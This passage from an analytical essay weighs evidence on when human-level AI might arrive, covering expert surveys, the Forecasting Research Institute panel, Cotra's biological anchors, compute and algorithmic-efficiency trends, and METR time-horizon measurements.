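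Grace and colleagues accept that such effects count against the accuracy of their forecasts, and write that even the average answer to a particular question may not be a good guide to the truth. The change in opinion between 2022 and 2023 is better supported than the date forecast in either year. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and the change is statistically significant among people who answered the same form of the question. But it came in the year after ChatGPT launched, when researchers were both learning new facts about language models and surrounded by public excitement about them.

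Adamczewski therefore advises against quoting a single year. He combines the HLMI and FAOL answers and recommends reporting two points from the result, a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He also recommends reporting how much experts disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1 percent and another quarter put it above 60 percent. Combining the questions is debatable, since it gives a figure between two answers that cannot both be right, but it at least stops writers from picking whichever answer suits their argument.

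All of these answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its FAQ that the results were "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them. The April 2026 review of AGI forecasting still treats the 2023 survey as the latest in the series.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. The panel is smaller and more mixed than the group Grace and colleagues surveyed, and includes economists, policy researchers and superforecasters as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see whether individuals change their minds.

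*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the panel's eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then said when they expected this to happen if it happened at all.

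The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

It would be a mistake to report that the experts expect AGI by 2050, because that date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. To include it, one can multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

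- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI passes 50 percent at some time in the late 2050s.

The multiplication is exact for any one person but only approximate for a group, because different panelists may give the median answers to the two questions. Suppose the first of three panelists gives AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The second gives 80 and 50 percent, and the third gives 30 and 90 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, and their product is 40 percent. But the panelists' overall probabilities for 2050 are 18, 40 and 27 percent, with a median of 27 percent. The shortcut works better if the people who think AGI most likely also expect it earliest, which is plausible but can't be checked from the published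 medians.

The panel's date is later than 2047, even though its threshold is in some ways lower, since it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered two and a half years after Grace and colleagues' respondents, following rapid progress. The later date does not show that experts have become more cautious, because the panel has different members and its question requires a commercial product and a majority vote. Panelists' repeated forecasts suggest that they have come to expect more from AI. In 2025, they estimated the size of AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8. Among those who answered again nine months later, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

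### A dispute over the panel's questions

The panel's first report drew criticism for a different question about the pace of progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for reality. Bouchard (2025) made two main objections in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

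The first was that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No option described a world where progress more or less stops, and Bouchard thought this would lead people to treat substantial progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists could also choose "slow" for anything slower, because they were only choosing the best match, and that some had thought the slow scenario had already come true. The scenario soon looked less ambitious for software. By May 2026, METR had measured a model that completed three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. But this doesn't settle whether the scenarios anchored panelists' answers, which the institute could test only by giving some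 panelists different scenarios.

Bouchard also objected that the institute had treated a predicted share of votes as a probability. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, but panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. Someone who is sure that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote does not think the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute accepted this point and corrected the report in December 2025 to give 23 percent as the predicted share.

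The 2026 AGI question does not have this flaw, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but it still depends on a future vote. Panelists who accept that a system is extremely capable might disagree for years about whether it meets the 90 percent standard in every occupation, in which case the majority would form some time after the capability arrived.

The next round, in May and June 2026, was about catastrophic risk, and the published highlights contain no new date for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2 percent chance that AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. These experts evidently think the likelihood of the argument's later steps depends on when powerful AI arrives.

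### Which arrival premises do the surveys support?

The table shows the years by which each survey or analysis reaches a given probability. The 20 and 80 percent dates for HLMI and FAOL come from Adamczewski's recalculation using the original method.

| Source and event | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | 2027 | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | 2037 | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
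| Adamczewski, both combined | – | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Expert panel, AGI (approximate) | – | 2039 | Late 2050s | 2100 |

The survey results support Dung's premise, which has a deadline of 2100, fairly well. In three of the four rows, the probability of human-level AI by then is about 80 percent, and only the figure for FAOL is below one-half. The HLMI figures are slightly too high to apply directly to Dung's premise, because respondents assumed that no major disruption would interrupt science, and the premise doesn't include that condition. Carlsmith's 65 percent by 2070 is close to the HLMI and AGI figures and well above the one for FAOL. None of the rows supports a probability under 10 percent for 2070, the kind of figure Carlsmith found "weirdly confident".

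The surveys give much less support to the claim that such AI will arrive in the 2030s. The panel's figures imply about a 20 percent chance by 2039. That may be enough to justify preparing for it, but anyone who asserts that AGI *will* arrive by then disagrees with most of the experts in these surveys. The thousand-year premise of Cappelen and colleagues easily fits most of the answers. The date of 2843 reflects a minority who think full automation will take many centuries or never happen, since Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.

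All of these events differ from the one in the arrival premise. HLMI is a higher standard than PAI in one respect, because a system could be dangerously good at hacking or persuasion without being able to wire a house. If PAI is enough for disempowerment, AI could become able to disempower humanity well before the dates forecast in the surveys. But HLMI may also fall short of what Dung's argument requires, because machines could do every job better than human workers and still lose a conflict with governments that have armies and their own AI systems.

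The definitions also leave out goals, so "unaided machines" could be thousands of separate tools, none of which makes long-term plans or aims to stay in operation. Grace and colleagues did ask a subset of respondents whether at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

The 2023 survey also included three versions of a question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent on two versions and 10 percent on the third, although between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version, gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The typical respondent therefore thinks human-level AI is likely this century and disempowerment unlikely. A philosopher who relies on these researchers'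 views about when AI will arrive should also report their views about disempowerment, or explain why the researchers are better judges of when AI will arrive than of what it will do.

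## Can trends in computing power give an arrival date?

Carlsmith and Dung both support their dates partly with a projection of computing power. People can count the operations that go into training a model, and the number has risen for years. A forecaster who wants a date from this trend needs three figures: the compute required to train the AI in question (R), the compute a developer can afford now (A), and the factor by which the affordable amount grows each year (g). The affordable amount reaches the required one after this many years:

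log(R/A) ÷ log(g)

Suppose the AI needs a trillion times more compute than anyone can afford today. If the affordable amount triples every year, the wait is about 25 years. If it grows tenfold every year, the wait is 12. Underestimating the requirement by a factor of ten adds only about two years to the wait when compute triples yearly. An error in the growth rate matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

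### From compute to capability

The calculation makes sense only if more compute produces more capable AI. The usual evidence is a scaling law that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight co-authors published in 2020. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. When they chose the model size and the amount of data to suit the budget, loss fell as a power of training compute, C:

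L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by only about 11 percent. Kaplan and his co-authors found similar laws for model size and data, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095 respectively.

The law can't hold without limit, because text is partly unpredictable and no model could bring the loss to zero. A more serious problem for forecasters is that the law predicts loss from compute, and nobody knows what loss corresponds to AGI. Dung accepts that scaling laws describe how well models predict text and that other abilities don't follow from them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The law therefore supports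 the idea that scale helps, but forecasters have to get R from another source.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. In a draft report of more than 200 pages, she tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would amount to transformative AI. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used biology to estimate in six ways how much computation it took to "train" a brain.

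Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median estimate for each anchor, assuming the training methods of 2020, and the weight Cotra gave it:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network; feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing; as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
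| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network; feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network; feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct counts of operations. For evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode worm. She raised her first estimate for the lifetime anchor about tenfold, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

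The three horizon anchors instead assume a model that does as much processing per second of experience as a brain, and multiply this by the number of examples it must learn from and the length of each example in seconds. A scaling law gives the number of examples from the size of the model. Cotra called the length of each example the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for predicting the next word, but might take months for learning to run a business. The effective horizon ranges from one second to a billion seconds, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

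She then projected how much computing developers could afford from 2025 on. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion and double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the output of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computing required roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

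For each year, the model multiplies the probability that the affordable compute meets each anchor's requirement by that anchor's weight, then adds up the results. This gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. The most important reason was that she changed which capabilities she was forecasting. She had pictured AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, which would require a smaller model and shorter horizons. Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from a change of definition, which no measurement of compute could have settled.

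### What Dung takes from Cotra

Dung takes from Cotra only the projection that the compute available for the largest training runs will grow by about ten orders of magnitude from 2025 to 2100. He does not use the anchors, and he replaces R with the hypothesis that scaling up present language models, perhaps with moderate adjustments, is enough for AGI. He argues that performance on nearly every interesting test has improved with scale, that nobody has identified an important capacity that does not improve, and that GPT-4 seemed closer to human-level reasoning than to GPT-1.

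The hypothesis that some amount of scaling is enough does not imply that ten orders of magnitude are enough. The half of Cotra's model that Dung left out can fill this gap. She expected a billion-dollar training run in 2025 to buy about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, so ten orders of magnitude more would be 4 × 10³⁶. That is well above the medians of the four lowest anchors, even if algorithms never improve. It falls just short of the long-horizon anchor, and short of the evolution anchor by a factor of about 25,000. Dung's premise can therefore hold under a wide range of views about the anchors, provided that scaling works at all.

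The growth he needs is also modest. Ten orders of magnitude over 75 years is about 36 percent a year, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* estimates that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has grown a little more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year.

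| Yearly growth | Basis | Years for ten orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36-fold | The projection Dung cites | 75 |
| 3.3-fold | Largest data center since August 2024 | 19 |
| 4-fold | Training compute since 2010, low estimate | 17 |
| 4.5-fold | Training compute, a middling figure | 15 |
| 6-fold | Training compute, high estimate | 13 |

If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the amount that Dung expects in 2100 would be available in about 2040. That date is not a reliable forecast. If computing gets cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed, spending on the largest run would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year, and after fifteen years a run that began at $1 billion would cost hundreds of times the world's annual output. Growth could slow well before money runs out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the top laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's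 total supply of AI compute because they have been taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply.

Dung's deadline leaves room for growth to slow. Five more years of 4.5-fold annual growth would cover a little over three of his ten orders of magnitude, and growth of 25 percent a year would then be enough to cover the rest by 2100. The recent figures make his deadline look cautious, but they can't establish an arrival in 2040, which would require the rapid growth to continue for another 15 years.

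### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, rejected the whole approach in 2021. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, gives two of Yudkowsky's reasons. He distrusted comparisons with biology, and he expected researchers to discover a new method that would make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built an airplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the day, but people were building them by 1920. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late because, if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

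Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model gave too low a probability for later years, because by then the field would probably have found ways to reach transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Training one giant model is a brute-force approach, so the year it becomes affordable is something like a latest date, and a cleverer method would bring arrival forward. This reply does not answer a skeptic who doubts that *any* amount of compute would be enough with methods like today's, and who sees no reason to expect better ones soon. Dung has to answer that skeptic, and brain comparisons do not help him do so.

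The anchors also have some odd consequences. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been training large models on too little data, and that the same compute would produce better models if they were smaller and trained on more text. This discovery made training more efficient, yet it pushed the arrival date back in Cotra's framework, because she had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now appeared to need more data. The evolution anchor, which some readers treated as a safe upper limit, counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment.

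Some later forecasters start from a guess about how long a task AI would have to manage, rather than a guess about brains. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that estimates the compute needed to automate software engineering by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

A second complaint is that Cotra chose the weights by judgment. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the required compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Alexander replies that the weights matter less than such a wide range might suggest, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the results. That is a good answer to someone who would weight the anchors differently, but the anchor he keeps still relies on a comparison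 with the brain.

Others have objected that the model's output merely repeats its assumptions. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, will continue, and complained that its elaborate structure depended on one or two loosely estimated numbers. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, considered Cotra's forecast the most informative available, but saw its many uncertain assumptions as a weakness.

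In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters predicted several of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with their figures, the model gives transformative AI a probability of about 35 percent by 2070. When the organizers asked them directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75 percent. They may have had good reasons to think that affordable compute would not produce transformative AI, or they may not have noticed what their own numbers implied. Their hardware predictions were also not obviously better than Cotra's. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* traces much of the difference between the outputs to how fast the price of computing will fall. It describes the superforecasters' predictions of that price for 2024 and 2030 as badly wrong, and also notes that Cotra considered her own figures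 unreliable after 2040.

Like all forecasts, Cotra's depends on assumptions, but she wrote them down as numbers, so people can now check some of them.

### What Cotra got wrong

John Crox did much of the checking in a 2025 review of a later model, in which the researcher Tom Davidson had extended Cotra's framework to include AI that speeds up AI research. Alexander reports the results in the retrospective. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

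They had been close on spending and on the price of computing, which Alexander considers impressive given the size of the boom that followed. Their main error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had said of this part of the model, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a well-defined test. Alexander thinks she should have assumed a faster rate instead, because by 2019 matching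 AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier still had plenty.

When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander remarks that this fits current opinion, and considers the episode encouraging for forecasters. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AGI had not arrived when he wrote, leaving the date untested, and because models like Cotra's helped to form the opinion that it matches. The inputs have been checked against events, which showed that one neglected input can move the answer by two decades. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research had noticed this risk earlier. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and thought her model overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges.

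The corrected figure is not settled. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a common scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate Crox had used. Over six years, threefold annual growth multiplies the value of a given amount of compute by about 700, and sixfold annual growth by about 47,000.

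Algorithmic progress also may not be separate from growth in compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Some of the gains that researchers attribute to better algorithms would then come from having more compute, and if the growth of compute slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too. A forecaster who multiplies the two rates and extends the product for decades ignores this dependence.

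### Advanced models with less compute than expected

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports an explanation from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who helped develop the 2020 scaling law. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that compute was a less accurate guide to the pace of the frontier than people had assumed. He still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research.

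*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. The disclosure also covers only one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

Even so, 10²⁶ operations is only a quarter of what Cotra expected the largest run to use in 2025, and a hundredth of her lowest anchor. How far these models are from the anchors also depends on how much algorithms have improved since 2020, because she stated the anchors in terms of 2020 methods. If algorithmic efficiency had grown 1.3-fold a year since then, as she assumed, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be worth about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2020 terms, still far below every anchor. At threefold a year it would be worth 7 × 10²⁸, which is past the lifetime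 anchor. At sixfold it would be worth 5 × 10³⁰, a little over one order of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor. The same training run can therefore look remote from transformative AI or fairly close to it, depending on the yearly growth in efficiency, which researchers know only to within a factor of two.

The disclosure counts most clearly against long timelines. Anyone who keeps all of Cotra's anchors and weights and corrects only the growth rates has to give up a median in the 2050s. The disclosure also counts against reading a date from raw compute alone, since some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were not especially large. Because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, the familiar growth rates rest partly on outside estimates of the kind McCandlish considers too high. If he is right, compute may have grown more slowly than the published trend,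 and algorithms may have contributed more.

Effective compute is a better measure, but forecasts based on it are harder to refute. When models improve faster than their compute explains, a forecaster can attribute the difference to better algorithms and so make almost any rate of progress fit afterwards. Forecasters can avoid this by committing to a rate of algorithmic progress beforehand, as Cotra did, and accepting the result if that rate turns out wrong.

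Rapid algorithmic progress somewhat strengthens Dung's premise. His ten orders of magnitude come almost entirely from cheaper hardware and larger budgets, so algorithmic progress adds to them and would offset much of any shortfall in hardware progress. But it gives no new support to his hypothesis that scaling is enough for AGI, and no growth rate can give an arrival date when the distance to AGI is unknown.

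Trends in computing power can inform planning without giving an arrival date. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan Google DeepMind's safety research on the assumption that general capabilities will not jump suddenly while compute and research effort grow gradually. They set no limit on how quickly capabilities could advance in calendar time. Because they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, they focus on safety measures that developers could add to existing training methods at short notice.

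## What does the progress of language models since 2022 show?

Because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, Dung also relies on what language models have learned to do. His main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. Far more capable models exist in December 2026, so his reasoning can be compared with later progress.

### Dung's argument from observed progress

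Between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4, language models improved on nearly every test and gained new abilities, such as few-shot learning, in which a trained model picks up an unfamiliar kind of task from a few examples. Dung grants that progress could still stop short of AGI. But since GPT-4 seemed to have covered well over half the distance from GPT-1 to human-level reasoning, he thinks it would be "quite coincidental" if improvement leveled off in the short distance left.

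How much of a coincidence it would be for progress to stop short of human-level reasoning depends on how far current methods could go in principle. On an invented scale, GPT-1 is at 0, GPT-4 is at 60 and human-level reasoning is at 100. If improvement is equally likely to stop at any point between 60 and the methods' limit, a limit of 1,000 makes the chance of stopping before 100 40/940, or about 4 percent. With a limit of 120, the chance is 40/60, or about 67 percent. Dung's inference is strong only if current methods have no limit near the human level.

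Language models might have a limit at the human level, since they learn from human text. Dung replies that models have other advantages over people, such as speed and a larger working memory, and so could learn superhuman reasoning from human data. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics. A model trained this way learns from whether its answer works, so nobody needs to have written the answer beforehand. This weakens the case for a limit at the human level in those two fields, but not in fields where no computer can check the answers.

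Dung's comparison between the two gaps also assumes that a model's abilities lie on one scale. GPT-4 could write a fair essay on almost any subject but still get long multiplications wrong, and no single number describes how far such a system's abilities are from a person's. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius for temperature, and argues that AI capability has no such scale.

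Even if tests measured ability perfectly, the last gains could take more effort than all the earlier ones, as happens with reductions in prediction error under the scaling laws. A model could also match people on every test without having any power over them, because exams and programming puzzles do not involve taking control of something that people are trying to defend.

These weaknesses would be serious for someone using the argument to predict AGI by 2030. They matter less to Dung, who only needs it to show that people can build AGI by 2100.

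### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to this style of reasoning. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with noticing that AI researchers treat an early success as the first step on a path to full intelligence. Someone who climbs a hill gains height but should not expect to reach the sky by climbing further. In the 1960s, researchers had programs that could prove simple theorems and solve puzzles, and they expected similar methods to produce general intelligence. In Dreyfus's view, they failed because nobody can write down people's everyday understanding of the world as facts and rules.

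Language models have largely overcome that obstacle. They pick up a great deal of common sense in training, without anyone writing it down for them, and can answer everyday questions that defeated older programs. This does not answer the general objection, because there may be another obstacle ahead. But Dung's evidence is better than a single first step. It covers many abilities and several generations of models built by broadly similar methods, and the improvement has continued for more than three years since GPT-4. An inference from a long series of improvements can still fail if the remaining progress differs in kind from the progress so far, so critics need to explain what the difference is.

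### Capacities that language models were said to lack

Dung also asks critics to specify what language models are missing. He lists capacities that researchers have said scaling cannot provide and argues that the models of 2023 already had versions of most of them.

Compositionality is the ability to understand and produce new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog". Language models now write long mathematical proofs and programs that would take a skilled engineer a day. Both are new combinations of many familiar parts, which critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that models could handle reliably. Models may not do this the way people do, but premise 1 does not depend on how they do it.

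The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT can describe and predict but cannot explain causes. Dung cited preliminary evidence that models represent causes, but acknowledged that their inner workings are too opaque for certainty. Later evidence comes mostly from models' behavior. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. A model could hardly do well at such work without tracking causes and effects, at least within software.

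Others have argued that a system needs perception or a body to understand what words mean. Dung pointed to early experiments that connected language models to robots. Models without bodies write software and prove theorems, which counts strongly against the objection as a prediction about intellectual work. The objection is stronger for physical work, which METR's tasks don't include.

The complaint that models learn poorly from little data has held up best. Leading models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Dung replies that a fair comparison is hard to make, and that models learn new tasks quickly after training. But reinforcement learning also takes many attempts. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new direction for research. A scientist may learn to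 make such choices well from a dozen projects, but models may be slow to learn this if they need thousands of scored examples.

### Measuring progress in human working time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, an attempt to measure progress in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an engineer at Google DeepMind described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

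Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain the method. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and wrote a program to score each one. The tasks range from looking up a fact to jobs that take many hours. Skilled professionals made about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

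log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the task's length in human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which p is one-half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With invented values of α = 6 and β = 0.75, and t in minutes, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The horizon for 80 percent success in the same example is about 71 minutes.

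A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

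*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

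| Model | Date of result | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, new tasks | About a working week | Faisal |

METR (2026) calculated in January that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. Going from a horizon of one 40-hour week to one of a 2,000-hour working year would take between five and six doublings. That would take about 20 months at the fastest of these rates and about 36 at the slowest, so a model would reach a one-year horizon between mid-2028 and late 2029 if the trend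 continued. Such a model would be able to do very long tasks of the kind METR tests, which is a narrower achievement than AGI.

### Criticisms of the time horizon

The human times behind METR's time horizons are uncertain, because the average leaves out failed attempts and experts supplied the times for 29 percent of the tasks. METR's original analysis treats these times as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

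*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a similar result for a variant of the measure that compares models' success rates with those of humans. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this variant would be only 36 minutes. Yet the projected date for human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026. Errors in the human baselines therefore have little effect on the trend unless they grow with the length of the task. They could, because METR may have used more skilled people for its harder tasks, and most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

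Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the start of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the growth that followed it looks more impressive than it was. This does not apply to the later growth from half an hour to several hours, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have risen exponentially.

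A model's measured time horizon depends more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits two different curves to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves rank the models very similarly and give similar horizons, but according to the paper, such horizons describe one benchmark and are not fixed properties of a model. METR's tasks are tidier than most work, since each comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The human times are those of someone new to the project, who would be much slower than an experienced colleague. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

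Companies' records of their own agents support the same conclusion. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described uneven performance by the coding agents its researchers use. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Completing about half of tasks that take around three hours is impressive, but such tasks take less than a tenth of a working week.

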